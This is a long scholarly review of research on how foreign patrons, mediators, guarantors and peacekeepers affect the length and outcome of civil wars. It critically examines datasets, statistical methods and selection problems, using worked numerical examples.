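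When both sides have patrons, the patrons' support can cancel out on the battlefield and still combine to make a settlement less likely. In the last row of the table, each side has the same monthly chance of winning as it had without support, but the chance of a settlement is a quarter of what it was, and the average war lasts 111 months. This matches Balch-Lindsay and colleagues' results for balanced intervention, which the review in Mason and Mitchell summarises as fewer negotiated settlements and longer wars.

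A patron with troops in the country can also block a deal that the combatants would accept. David Cunningham argues that a settlement then needs the patron's consent too, and that this is a particular problem when the patron has aims of its own. In the basic bargaining example, both combatants would rather accept any deal that gave the rebels between 0.3 and 0.55 than fight. If the rebels' patron refused anything below 0.5, only deals between 0.5 and 0.55 would remain. If the government's patron also refused anything above 0.45, there would be no deal that all four could accept.

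### Outsiders who do not take sides

Regan's 2002 study associated neutral interventions, in which the outsider wants the war to end whoever wins, with much longer wars. However, the study included few such interventions and left out diplomacy.

Regan and Aydin (2006), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, added mediation to the analysis and allowed the effect of each intervention to fade with time, so that a weapons shipment from three years ago would count for less than one from last month. They found that mediation greatly shortened the expected duration of wars. Once they accounted for diplomacy, they found that economic interventions could shorten wars too, which reverses Regan's earlier result.

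The reversal suggests that part of the apparent harm from economic intervention came from what the earlier study left out. For instance, if outsiders tended to use economic pressure in wars without mediation, then in a model with no variable for mediation, the estimated effect of economic pressure would include the effect of having no talks. The new treatment of time may also have contributed, because these estimates depend strongly on which months a researcher marks as having intervention.

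It is less clear how much of the shortening that Regan and Aydin found was due to mediation. Combatants often agree to mediation when they already want to end the war, so mediated wars may be closer to ending anyway. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and found only a weak correlation (0.26) between mediation and lasting settlement, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

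Research on the United Nations shows the opposite pattern to research on patrons. *Give War a Chance Revisited*, by Etienne and Peters, describes a 2004 study by Karl DeRouen and David Sobek of civil wars from 1944 to 1997. UN involvement increased the expected time until either side won and reduced the expected time until a truce or treaty.

These two effects could leave the length of wars almost unchanged. In the first example, suppose that UN involvement halves each side's monthly chance of winning and raises the monthly chance of a settlement from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The average war would last 65 months instead of 67, but the share ending in a settlement would rise from 53 to 77 per cent. A researcher who looked only at duration could conclude that the UN had achieved nothing. Etienne and Peters also point out that the UN tends to get involved in complicated conflicts, which probably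 makes its record look worse than it is.

### Guarantees of a peace agreement

Barbara Walter argues that civil wars rarely end in a settlement because disarmament creates a commitment problem. Countries that make peace with each other can keep their armies and retreat behind their borders, but the two sides in a civil war eventually have to combine or disband their forces. They may therefore reject a deal, or abandon one they have signed, even if they have resolved every issue they were fighting over.

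Walter found that combatants often got close to peace. They held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 wars, and 16 of these negotiations produced at least a ceasefire agreement. Only eight wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years. In six of the eight, an outside power had guaranteed the safety of both sides while they carried out the agreement. Every settlement with such a guarantee lasted, whereas only two of the 35 wars without one ended in a lasting settlement.

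Comparing six out of six with two out of 35 exaggerates the difference, because 24 of the 35 wars had no serious negotiations and so no agreement to guarantee. A fairer comparison includes only the 17 wars with negotiations, in which all six with guarantees succeeded and two of the other 11 did. Even in this comparison, if guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six would be among the eight successes is only about 1 in 440.

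The two exceptions were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter argues that they support the theory, because neither side in these wars had a large partisan army to disband. The leaders could buy the loyalty of existing generals or tribes instead.

Walter argues that a guarantee is believable only if the outside power has its own interest in keeping the promise, is strong enough to punish violations, and can show its resolve, such as by placing troops where an attack would involve them. An outsider with no stake in the country may therefore be a poor guarantor. Britain had a long colonial history in Zimbabwe, and Syria had strong interests in Lebanon. A guarantor can care about what happens, but it must not help either side win.

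A simple calculation shows how much rebels must trust a guarantor before they sign a settlement. Suppose the settlement gives them 0.45 of what is in dispute, continuing the war is worth 0.3 to them, and they would lose everything if the government attacked after they disarmed. If they expect an attack unless the guarantor prevents one, they should sign only if they think the guarantor is at least 67 per cent likely to do so. Walter thinks real combatants are more cautious and may reject even a plan that is 95 per cent safe.

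*Civil War Termination* (2013), a paper by Fearon and Laitin, formally models a similar problem. The government and the rebels can agree to share power at any time, but each knows that sharing power is a lottery between gaining full control and being wiped out. Fighting on may be safer, particularly for a side that hopes its military position will improve.

The perfect record of guarantees may overstate their effect. Walter classifies the Lebanese war of 1975–76 as a successful settlement, but most histories date the war from 1975 to 1990. The guarantee there was a force of 30,000 Syrian troops, and Walter acknowledges that involvement on that scale blurs the line between a settlement the parties reach and one an outsider imposes. Guarantors may also prefer agreements that already look likely to last. And if a guarantee fails, supporters of the theory can say it was never credible.

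Rwanda, which falls after Walter's data end, illustrates this last difficulty. In a later book, Walter attributes the collapse of the Arusha Accords to the outside powers' failure to make a credible commitment. This is persuasive given how quickly most of the peacekeepers left, but a negotiator would have needed to know in 1993 that the promise was weak.

### Ending a war and keeping the peace

An outside guarantee only makes an acceptable deal safe to carry out. Walter says explicitly that it cannot stop a war the combatants want to continue, so the finding does not mean that sending a neutral force into an ongoing war will end it. If both armies expect to win, or no division satisfies both, there is no deal to guarantee. A mediator or an outsider with money might still change the terms, and a patron might change the military balance, but these are different tasks from protecting soldiers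 while they disarm.

Researchers also measure success at the two tasks differently. They estimate the hazard that fighting stops when they study help in ending a war, and the hazard that it starts again when they study peacekeeping after an agreement. A force that arrives after the last battle cannot directly affect when the fighting stopped, even if it is good at keeping it from starting again.

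Outside troops promised as part of a settlement can help end a war before they arrive. In 1979, the rebel Patriotic Front signed the agreement that ended the war in Zimbabwe only after Britain promised to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. Robert Mugabe later said their presence in the rebels' assembly areas was vital because it prevented attacks by Rhodesian forces. A dataset that recorded only troops who arrived during the fighting would omit this intervention, even though the expectation of it made the settlement possible.

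Guarantors do not always need many soldiers. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia backed the 1972 settlement in Sudan with little more than a personal promise that returning rebels would be safe. That agreement gave the south its own regional government and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. In Lebanon in 1958, 14,000 American troops backed a vague agreement on a coalition cabinet. Walter suggests that outside forces and detailed power-sharing can partly substitute for each other, although six cases are too few to establish this.

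Researchers still debate how guarantees work. In *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022) describe an emerging consensus that outsiders can secure peace by helping with commitment problems. Some researchers think this works mainly through military coercion, while others emphasise non-military instruments. *Civil War Termination* reports that Doyle and Sambanis found in 2006 that peace broke down sooner after wars without complex international peacekeeping operations.

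### "Give war a chance"

The strategist Edward Luttwak argued in 1999 that outsiders should often leave wars alone. He thought war brings peace when one side wins or both are exhausted. A ceasefire imposed from outside prevents either outcome and gives the armies time to rest, recruit and rearm. If the war continues until one side is defeated, the loser can no longer restart it and the winner can consolidate its power.

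Some figures support Luttwak's argument. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that civil wars ending in a negotiated settlement are twice as likely to start again as those ending in victory, and that the renewed wars are about 50 per cent deadlier. War returned after 17 per cent of government victories and 6 per cent of rebel victories. Etienne and Peters tested the argument directly with data from 1942 to 1999 and found that civil wars without outside intervention were less likely to recur.

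But wars without intervention were probably easier to finish. Etienne and Peters cite an earlier study by Regan in which settled conflicts lasted an average of seven years with outside intervention and a year and a half without it. Many of the short conflicts may have been small rebellions that the government crushed quickly and that would have been unlikely to recur whatever outsiders did. Etienne and Peters also define intervention to include military, economic and diplomatic measures, so their result applies to arms deliveries as much as to the ceasefires that Luttwak criticised.

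A similar problem affects the comparison between settlements and victories. Combatants tend to negotiate when neither can defeat the other, so a settlement usually leaves two capable armies in the country. Those armies might have kept fighting for many years without an agreement. Since military victories tend to come early, outsiders who wait for a decisive end to a long war may wait indefinitely.

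The extra fighting needed to win also counts against Luttwak's proposal. Suppose that a settlement is available now, that the risk of a new war is 30 per cent after a settlement and 15 per cent after a victory, and that a new war would last six years. Victory would then prevent 0.9 years of later fighting on average, so holding out for it would reduce the total only if it were less than 11 months away. The final months of a war can also be the worst for civilians on the losing side.

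Luttwak's argument also applies poorly to wars in which patrons are already involved. If neutral outsiders stay away, the patrons will probably keep sending weapons, and the war will not run its natural course. The argument is easier to reconcile with one-sided intervention than with neutrality, since Balch-Lindsay and colleagues found that such support brings victory sooner. Rebels who needed foreign help to win may find it harder to hold power than those who won on their own, so the low rate of renewed war after rebel victories does not necessarily strengthen the case for backing rebels.

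Rwanda's war ended in a decisive victory for the Rwandan Patriotic Front, but only after the genocide had begun. The Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict later concluded that sending back as few as 5,000 peacekeepers could have prevented much of the killing.

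## Studies of rival patrons and kinds of support

Interventions labeled "balanced" can differ in how many patrons each side has, whether those patrons are enemies of one another, and what they provide. More recent studies look at these differences.

### What the Uppsala support data record

Much of this work depends on UCDP's data on outside support. The most detailed version has one row for each combination of supporter, recipient and opponent in each year from 1975 to 2017. Three states helping a government against one rebel group in 1990 would take up three rows, each listing the kinds of help one state gave that year. A researcher can see when a patron that began with training moved on to sending troops. The rows do not include amounts, so a patron that gives rebels a few thousand dollars and one that pays their entire army both appear as providing funding.

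Patrons often hide what they send, so the compilers could not confirm every claim. Meier explains that they marked unconfirmed support as alleged if the claim was widespread and influential. They left out accusations that appeared only in a rival's state-controlled media. The two summary versions of the data contain only confirmed support. Coverage is complete only for years with at least 25 battle deaths, so the data are unreliable on what patrons do during lulls in the fighting.

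### Counting pairs of opposed patrons

In a working paper dated November 2025, Han and Keskin used these data to count what they call competitive intervener dyads, which are pairs of states that back opposite sides in the same war. The number of dyads is the number of states helping the government multiplied by the number helping the rebels. If two states back one side and one backs the other, there are two dyads. Another state would raise the count to three by joining the side with two backers, or to four by joining the side with one.

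They estimated a Cox model with data on 1,677 conflict-years. Both sides had foreign support in 540 of those. The table converts the coefficients in their main results into hazard ratios and adds approximate 95 per cent ranges based on the standard errors.

| | Hazard multiplied by | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Each dyad | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Each dyad of rival states | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
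| Each dyad of non-rival states | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Support for one side only | 0.86 | 0.68 to 1.09 |

The paper's text gives different figures for the effect of a dyad in different passages, ranging from 7 to 10.5 per cent, but the coefficient in the main table is −0.11, which exponentiates to 0.90.

One-sided support has no statistically significant effect, although the range includes a hazard almost a third lower. The estimate is close to the one for a single dyad, so these figures suggest that a war with one non-rival patron on each side ends about as readily as a war in which only one side has a patron. The difference grows with the number of dyads, and four dyads cut the hazard to 0.64 of its level without support. Han and Keskin did not include a separate term for having patrons on both sides, so the estimate per dyad may partly reflect the change from one-sided to two-sided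 support.

Rivals are states that have a history of treating each other as enemies, or at least have unresolved disputes and occasional hostilities. More than half of the two-sided conflict-years, 303 of 540, included at least one pair of rivals backing opposite sides. Iraq's war with its Kurdish parties had the most, with seven rival pairs out of 12. Six states, including Turkey, France and the Soviet Union, backed the Iraqi government, and Iran and Syria backed the Kurds.

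The main model doesn't establish that rival patrons do more to prolong a war, though it is plausible. The gap between 0.71 and 0.90 is about one and a half times its standard error if the two estimates are roughly independent, so it could be due to chance. The gap is much clearer in the versions that assume a Weibull or a constant hazard. However, those versions use 1,665 conflict-years, as many as the model without rivalry, even though the rivalry data stop in 2015. It is unclear how Han and Keskin treated the last two years.

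A bigger worry is that UCDP enters each coalition member separately. In 2014 the Afghan government therefore had 50 backers and the Taliban had four, which makes 200 dyads, or about 5 per cent of all the dyads in the data. Taken literally, the model implies that 200 dyads would cut the hazard to less than a billionth of its normal level. If the coalition counted as one patron, there would be four dyads. Merging coalitions or using the logarithm of the number of dyads would be natural checks, but the paper reports neither.

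Multiplication also magnifies the problem of secret support. Han and Keskin excluded cases of alleged support. Suppose ten states openly back a government and one state secretly arms the rebels. The war has ten dyads if the compilers could confirm the secret help, but if they could not, it has none and counts as one-sided.

### Whose consent a deal needs

Additional patrons could make a war harder to end because, as David Cunningham argues in *Blocking Resolution* (2010), a settlement needs their consent too. If each of four patrons has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a given deal, and they decide independently, all four will accept it only 41 per cent of the time.

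This argument concerns the total number of patrons, so it treats four patrons as equally hard to satisfy whether three of them back the government or each side has two, although the first arrangement has three dyads and the second has four. Han and Keskin included both counts in one model and found that each extra patron multiplies the hazard by 0.97 and each extra dyad by 0.92. In a war with two patrons against one, a new patron would therefore multiply the hazard by 0.90 if it joined the stronger side and by 0.83 if it joined the weaker side.

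So where patrons stand seems to matter, as well as how many there are. But this is weak evidence against Cunningham, whose argument is about states with independent goals. Most of the smaller contributors in Afghanistan probably had neither the wish nor the power to block a settlement, so including them makes the average patron look like less of an obstacle than a patron with a serious stake would be.

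Han and Keskin add that each pair of opposed patrons has its own reasons for distrust. Each patron may conceal how much support it is willing to send, and battles between the local armies reveal little about this. Even if the combatants reach a deal, each patron may expect the other to resume deliveries afterward. Patrons on the same side may also disagree about how far to trust the enemy's backers, which makes it hard for that side to agree on an offer. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by counting pairs of opposed patrons, because all of them predict longer wars.

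In *Networks of Third-Party Interveners and Civil War Duration* (2012), Aysegul Aydin and Patrick Regan distinguished patrons that join others on the same side from patrons that oppose them. According to Han and Keskin, Aydin and Regan argue that opposed interventions signal a long-term commitment, which encourages the combatants to refuse concessions and even to play rival sponsors off against each other for more resources. Playing sponsors off against each other requires patrons to react to each other's deliveries, which is hard to detect in yearly records that list who gave what but not how much.

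### Competition without escalation

Noel Anderson argues that rival patrons limit their support. Each wants its client to win, but giving enough help to win the war might bring it into direct conflict with the other patron. The Conflict Research Society, which gave Anderson's *Wars Without End* its 2026 book prize, summarises the argument as patrons sending enough to keep their clients fighting but too little for them to win. In *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars*, the dissertation behind the book, Anderson (2016) concludes that patrons who fear escalation often care more about not losing than about winning.

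An invented example shows when this restraint makes sense. Suppose a patron values victory at 5, a stalemate at −2, and a direct clash with the rival patron at −40. Limited help produces a stalemate. Massive help brings victory unless it provokes a clash. The patron should send massive help only if it estimates the risk of a clash at less than about 16 per cent. If the value of a clash is only −9, because the rival is weak or neither side has nuclear weapons, the patron should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

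In a review of Anderson's book for *Ethics & International Affairs* (2025), Bethany Lacina objects that patrons' restraint should vary a great deal from war to war. Anderson's case studies of Angola and Afghanistan, and the shorter one of Syria, all centre on the danger of a clash between Washington and Moscow, and other patrons may not be as cautious. Han and Keskin mention the Republic of the Congo in 1997, where both sides had foreign backing but the war reached a decisive outcome within months of the patrons' direct involvement.

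The statistics fit the main pattern Anderson describes. A podcast from the Irregular Warfare Initiative reports that, in Anderson's work, competitive intervention is associated with a 50 per cent lower likelihood that a war ends. Lacina finds another result harder to reconcile with the theory. If only the presence of a rival stops patrons from winning wars for their clients, wars with a single, unrestrained patron should be the shortest. In Anderson's data, wars without any patron ended soonest, although the difference from wars with one-sided support was not statistically significant. A defender of the theory could reply that a lone patron may still hold back because of the expense, or may send the wrong kind of help, but then fear of escalation is only one of several reasons for indecisive support.

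Han and Keskin's data allow a rough test of whether competition between the superpowers had an extra effect. They added a variable for wars in which the United States and Russia, or earlier the Soviet Union, backed opposite sides. It multiplies the hazard by 0.84, with a range of 0.30 to 2.4. There were only 53 such conflict-years, so the data can neither confirm nor rule out a large extra effect.

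Anderson also argues that wars became shorter on average after the Cold War partly because fewer of them had rival patrons. In the figures Lacina cites, the share fell from about 40 to 20 per cent. If such wars last twice as long as others, that fall would shorten the average war by about a seventh. But Han and Keskin estimate that during the Cold War wars ended at less than half the rate they did afterwards, even after allowing for the number of dyads. On those numbers, most of the change had other causes.

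### Support as a subsidy for stalemate

*Civil Wars Worldwide, 1944-2006*, a draft chapter of Schulhofer-Wohl's book *Quagmire in Civil War* (2020), gives the combatants more of a role. It treats foreign support as a subsidy that makes it cheaper for them to keep fighting. They can try to take and hold territory, which is expensive but may win the war, or they can rely on raids and shelling, which cost less but do little to decide it. A quagmire is most likely when outsiders have strong interests in the country, escalation is costly and the stakes of victory are low.

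Suppose that raiding costs a rebel army 10 a year, and that accepting the available settlement would mean losing concessions worth 6 a year. Without help, the rebels settle. If a patron pays half the cost of the raids, fighting on costs them only 5, so they continue. An offensive would cost another 60 and raise their chance of a victory worth 100 by 30 percentage points. The expected gain is only 30, so they don't attempt it, though they would if victory were worth more than 200. The patron doesn't need to limit its aid to produce this stalemate, because the rebels themselves prefer to spend the money on raids rather than an offensive.

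To identify quagmires, Schulhofer-Wohl first predicted the length of 140 wars from features such as income, terrain and the size of the army before the war. A war counts as a quagmire if it lasted much longer than predicted. The war over Nagorno-Karabakh counts even though it lasted only 43 months. He left support out of the prediction because the course of a war affects how much support it attracts.

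Thirty of the 140 wars qualified. But the cut-off is the 15th percentile of a standard normal distribution, so ordinary variation alone would put about 21 wars beyond it. Many of the 30 may have lasted longer than predicted for no reason that a general theory could explain.

Schulhofer-Wohl then tested whether foreign interests predict quagmires. Being an oil or gas exporter raised the probability of a quagmire by 14 percentage points, and higher imports from NATO members before the war also raised it slightly. Closeness to a great power had no clear effect. These variables measure why outsiders might care about a country, but the analysis does not show whether they gave any support. Oil can also prolong a war that has no outside patron if armed groups fight over the revenue. As the chapter describes it, the model has 11 explanatory variables and 24 interactions, which is a lot to estimate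 from 30 quagmires. The subsidy argument explains incentives persuasively, but this test adds only a little evidence for it.

### Money, weapons and troops

Kinds of support also differ in how easily an opponent can judge them. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, focus on fungible support, which the recipient can put to many uses. A government can roughly judge the threat from foreign troops when it sees them arrive, but if the rebels receive cash, it has to guess how much will become fighting power. In their model, this uncertainty leads the government to fight on when it could have settled.

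In a simplified version, the dispute is worth 1 and each side loses 0.05 by going to war. A foreign battalion gives the rebels a chance of winning somewhere between 0.38 and 0.42. The rebels know the exact figure, but the government considers every value in that range equally likely. The government's best offer is 0.37, which is enough to satisfy even the strongest rebels, so there is peace. If the rebels receive cash instead, their chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The average is still 0.4, but an offer that satisfied the strongest rebels would now give too much away to weaker ones. The government's best offer is therefore 0.35, which the rebels reject half the time.

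In this example, the chance of agreement equals the combined cost of war divided by the width of the government's uncertainty, up to a maximum of 1. Uncertainty therefore doesn't reduce the chance of agreement unless it is wider than the combined cost of war.

Sawyer and colleagues found that wars were less likely to end when rebels received highly fungible support, which they say includes both money and guns. According to Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, a summary of their article, wars in which rebels received money were less than half as likely to end as those in which they received other support. Wars tended to be shorter when foreign troops supported rebels and longer when they supported governments. Collier and colleagues also found that wars tended to be shorter when outsiders intervened militarily on the rebels' side.

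Uncertainty is only one possible reason why funding for rebels is associated with longer wars. Cash also lowers the rebels' own costs of fighting, which would make them less willing to settle even if the government knew exactly how they spent it. The result for guns makes this explanation more plausible, because guns are also associated with longer wars, even though a government can probably judge a shipment of rifles more easily than a bank transfer. Studying timing could help tell the explanations apart. The effect of a steady payment should fade as the government learns from battles what the money buys if the problem is uncertainty, but should last as long as the money does if the problem is cost.

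UCDP counts paying for someone else's arms shipment as funding, even though the rebels cannot spend that money on anything else. A study that relies on UCDP's categories will therefore treat some military aid as fungible when it is not.

Patrons may also send money to particular kinds of rebels. Sawyer and colleagues tried to address this with an instrument, a variable that influences how much money rebels receive but has no other connection with when wars end. Siegel (2018) explains in *How Rebels' Goals Affect the Provision and Impact of Military Support* that they chose the average GDP of the three main aid-giving countries in each year. That figure is the same for every war in a given year and tends to rise over time, so it could reflect other changes between earlier and later years, including the end of the Cold War. The instrument therefore does little to strengthen the case.

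### What the rebels want and how strong their patron is

Siegel's University of Maryland dissertation begins by distinguishing rebels who want to overthrow the government from rebels who want to secede. Separatists can often pursue their aim with a long guerrilla war, for which money, light weapons and sanctuary may be enough. Rebels who want to take the capital usually have to beat the army in open battle, so they need heavy weapons, training or foreign troops.

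A patron's strength affects how long its help will last. A weak patron may have to stop when the government retaliates. A patron about as strong as the government can resist such pressure, and it has a reason to keep going, since a long rebellion wears down a competitor. Algeria supported separatists in Moroccan-ruled territory throughout the 1980s, when the two countries had similar military capabilities. A much stronger patron gains little from slowly weakening a neighbour it already outmatches, so it is unlikely to keep sending small amounts of help. But only such a patron can easily supply what rebels need to take a capital.

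Siegel analysed 732 years of separatist rebellion and 910 years of rebellion aimed at the central government between 1975 and 2009, comparing years with outside support to matched years without it. A patron counted as about equal to the government if it had between 35 and 65 per cent of their combined military capabilities. Three of the 12 combinations of rebel aim, patron strength and type of support were associated with longer wars.

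| Rebels' aim | Support | Yearly chance of ending without it | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Lighter help from a patron of similar strength | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Separation | Heavier help from a stronger patron | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| Overthrow | Heavier help from a stronger patron | 25.1% | 11.5% |

These are large differences. If the yearly chances stayed constant, a separatist war would last about 14 years with the first kind of support and five years without it. The second result is weaker than the other two, significant only at the 10 per cent level.

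The theory also predicts that heavier help from a patron of similar strength will prolong separatist wars, but Siegel found no such effect. This is awkward because a patron that provides sanctuary and then adds training moves from a category with a large effect to one with almost none. Siegel suggests that patrons may increase their help when separatists are already losing, which would hide its effect. The two estimates are also so imprecise that the real effects might be similar. Imprecision also means that the other combinations may not be harmless. The estimate for heavier help to separatists from weaker patrons is nearly as large as the estimate for such help from stronger patrons, but it is too uncertain to be significant.

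These results are difficult to combine with those of Sawyer and colleagues. Siegel groups money with sanctuary and supplies, and puts a patron's support in the heavier group if it includes any training, heavy weapons or troops. This grouping could hide a separate effect of money. And if foreign soldiers help rebels win quickly while training keeps them fighting, Siegel's estimate for heavier support is an average of two opposite effects.

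## Separating the effect of support from expectations and selection

Wars with outside support may last longer because patrons choose wars that would have been long anyway. Suppose there are 200 wars and support has no effect on any of them. In 100 of them, one side is much stronger and each war lasts 12 months. In the other 100, the sides are evenly matched and each war lasts 84 months. Patrons enter 20 per cent of the lopsided wars and 80 per cent of the even ones. The wars with support then last about 70 months on average, and the wars without it about 26.

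A researcher who knew which wars were evenly matched could compare wars with and without support within each group, and would find no difference in duration. But suppose the researcher's measure of military balance puts one war in five in the wrong group. Wars labelled even then last 80 months on average with support and 48 without it, while wars labelled lopsided last 48 and 16. Controlling for the measure reduces the false gap only from 43 months to 32. Since measures of rebel strength are often rough, controlling for them may leave much of the selection effect in place.

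### Which wars patrons choose

Stephen Gent argues in *Going in When It Counts* (2008) that patrons intervene when their help will make the most difference to the outcome. For a patron of the government, this tends to be when the rebels are strong. Suppose a government has a strength of 10, a patron can add 5, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Against rebels with a strength of 1, help raises the government's chance from 91 to 94 per cent. Against rebels with a strength of 10, it raises the chance from 50 to 60 per cent. If patrons enter only the second kind of war, governments with help win 60 per cent of the time and governments without it 91 per cent, so help looks harmful even though it raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points in the wars patrons entered.

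Gent's evidence is that intervention for rebels is associated with more rebel victories, but intervention for governments is not associated with more government victories. His argument can explain this pattern, but so can the simpler idea that governments already have plenty of firepower and gain little from more.

It is less clear which rebels attract patrons. By the same formula, help adds most to the chances of very weak rebels, raising them from 9 to 38 per cent in the first war. But Albornoz and Hauk's model implies that patrons are more willing to help an opposition that already has its own resources.

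The direction of the bias also depends on which wars are long. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009) argue in *It Takes Two* that strong rebels who threaten the government militarily tend to fight short wars and win concessions, while weak rebels can hold out for years in remote areas where the government cannot defeat them. If so, the lengths in the opening example should be swapped, with even wars lasting 12 months and lopsided ones 84. If patrons still preferred the even wars, wars with support would average 26 months and wars without it 70, so support would seem to shorten wars by almost two-thirds even if it had no effect.

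Other features of a war may affect both its length and whether it draws outside support. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* finds five factors strongly related to duration. Wars that begin with a coup or revolution tend to be short, and many probably end before a patron could send anything, which would make unsupported wars look short. Rebels who fund themselves with opium, diamonds or coca tend to fight long wars. They may also need a patron less, which would make unsupported wars look long.

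### Predicting support before explaining duration

In *External interventions and the duration of civil wars*, Elbadawi and Sambanis tried to deal with selection by replacing actual support with predicted support. According to Potter and Scott (2010), in *Issues in third-party intervention research and the role of destruction in conflict*, Elbadawi and Sambanis did this in two steps, first estimating the probability of intervention with a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Their version of the model allows for lasting differences between cases that are not recorded in the data. Intervention was more likely in wars with many casualties and when there had also been war in the previous period, and less likely in ethnic wars.

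They then used these predicted probabilities to explain duration in an ordered probit model, which estimates how likely a war is to fall into each of several ordered categories, such as short, medium and long. They found that wars with a higher predicted probability of intervention tended to last longer, and concluded that support for rebels prolongs wars. They kept multilateral peace operations separate because these usually arrive when a war is ending or after a ceasefire, so counting them as intervention would make outsiders seem better at ending wars than they are.

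Potter and Scott call this an instrumental variables method and think it deals with selection effectively. As with the instrument that Sawyer and colleagues used for money, at least one predictor must affect the length of the war only through support. Suppose 200 similar wars each have one potential patron. In half of them, an unrelated event, such as the sudden death of the patron's leader, cuts the chance of support from 60 to 30 per cent. Those wars last 52 months on average and the others 58. The others last six months longer because 30 more in every hundred receive support, so support adds 6/0.3 = 20 months to each war that receives it.

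Small violations of this condition can cause large errors in the estimate. If the new leader also pressed for peace talks, and that pressure alone shortened the wars by three months, the estimate would still be 20 months but the true effect would be 10.

None of the three predictors that Potter and Scott list seems to meet the condition. Heavy casualties often indicate that both armies are capable, which affects how long they can fight whether or not they have patrons. Ethnic divisions may also make a settlement harder to reach, regardless of outside support. A poor predictor can even make the bias worse. In the opening example, a researcher who predicted support from military balance would give lopsided wars a 20 per cent chance of receiving it and evenly matched wars an 80 per cent chance. Since the evenly matched wars last 72 months longer, the second step would imply that support adds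 72/0.6 = 120 months, compared with a false gap of 43 months in the raw data.

The third predictor has a further problem because longer wars have more periods that follow a period of war. If the predicted chance of support is 10 per cent in a war's first year and 30 per cent in every later year, it averages 10 per cent for a one-year war and 26 per cent for a five-year war. Unless the second step corrects for this, longer wars will have higher average predictions even if support has no effect. The result may still be right, but the two-step method gives less protection against selection than Potter and Scott suggest.

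### Rebels who wait for help

A predicted probability of support can also reflect the rebels' expectation of help. Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2005), in *Expectations, Rivalries, and Civil War Duration*, argue that this expectation can prolong a war even if no help arrives. They studied governments with an interstate rival. Rebels may expect the rival to send troops or money, and so refuse to settle until their own resources run out.

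Rebels can have good reason to wait for the rival's help. Suppose the settlement on offer is worth 0.3 to them, fighting with that help would be worth 0.5, and each month of waiting reduces their payoff by 0.01. If help has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each month, they expect to wait 20 months and lose 0.2, so waiting is worth 0.3, the same as settling. If the monthly chance is any higher, they will fight on. A dataset would list the war as unsupported while they waited. Because this waiting lengthens wars without support, comparing them with supported wars could understate how much patrons prolong wars overall.

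Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski estimated when rivals are most likely to intervene, using a probit model and a multinomial logit model, which can give separate probabilities for different kinds of help. They treated the predicted probabilities as the rebels' expectations and included them in an analysis of war duration. Higher expectations of rival intervention were associated with substantially longer wars, especially in transparent societies.

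Using rivals has an advantage over using casualties because a rivalry usually begins before the civil war and does not depend on how the fighting goes. But governments with rivals may differ from others in ways that also affect duration, such as having larger armies or borders that are harder to close.

The finding on transparency is hard to fit into the bargaining model. Rebels need information to form an expectation of help, so transparency may well strengthen the effect. But the government can presumably see the same information and should improve its offer, as in Cetinyan's model. Waiting for help can prolong the war only if the government thinks help is less likely than the rebels do, or if it cannot concede more.

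Expectations can matter even when the outsider does not plan to help either side win. In *Expecting Elections*, Metternich (2011) studies international organisations that tie their military interventions to democratisation. Rebels with a strong army but little public support have a reason to keep fighting if they expect outsiders to impose elections, because they would probably lose the vote and the more popular side cannot credibly promise not to use the power it would gain. Metternich tested the argument with Cox hazard models.

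### Cheap and costly signals

If expectations matter, how foreign states create them should matter too. *Cheap Signals with Costly Consequences* (Thyne 2006) compares two kinds of signal in a study of how civil wars start. Costly signals are those a state would not send lightly, which Thyne measured with sanctions, troop mobilisations, alliances and trade ties. The cheap signals came from events data, which record day-to-day dealings between governments, including verbal threats and expressions of support.

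Thyne predicted that costly signals would not affect the risk of war because both sides can see them and adjust their demands. A cheap signal hostile to the government may lead the opposition to expect help that never comes, and so demand too much. As predicted, cheap hostile signals made civil war more likely, cheap supportive signals made it less likely, and costly signals had no clear effect.

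An earlier conference paper, *Good neighbors, bad neighbors, and domestic disputes* (Thyne 2005), gives an example of a cheap signal. In his 2005 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush told the Iranian people, "As you stand for your own liberty, America stands with you." Iranians could not tell from this whether the United States would send weapons, impose sanctions or do nothing.

The conference paper used events data from 1948 to 1992 and added measures of relations between states to two existing models of how civil wars begin. It also predicted that military hostility from abroad would raise the risk of civil war, because it distracts the government and may bring weapons to the rebels. In the 2006 article, Thyne instead expected costly signals to make no difference. He had already worked with data of this kind, so the match between the later prediction and the results is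 somewhat less impressive.

Hostile words may also precede a war without causing it. If a government begins to repress a restless minority, foreign leaders will criticise it, and a war that was already likely may break out soon afterwards. This seems less likely to explain the difference between cheap and costly signals, because sanctions and mobilisations should respond to the same trouble. However, the group of costly signals mixes hostile acts, such as sanctions, with friendly ties, such as alliances, and a lack of clear effects could also reflect imprecise estimates.

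### Intervention with expectations held constant

Watanabe (2022), in *Do International Interventions Prolong Civil Conflicts?*, examined how both actual and expected intervention affect the duration of civil conflicts. The study covered interventions by individual states, which made up about 90 per cent of the interventions in Regan's data. Watanabe used a logit model to estimate how likely each type of intervention was in each conflict, then used survival analysis to estimate the effect of actual intervention while holding that predicted probability constant.

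With this control, actual intervention did not directly lengthen conflicts. Watanabe also found that intervention may indirectly shorten conflicts through expectations, the opposite of what Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski found. The two studies define expectations differently. Expected help from a known rival of the government may encourage rebels to wait, while a high chance of intervention from anywhere may persuade the government to concede.

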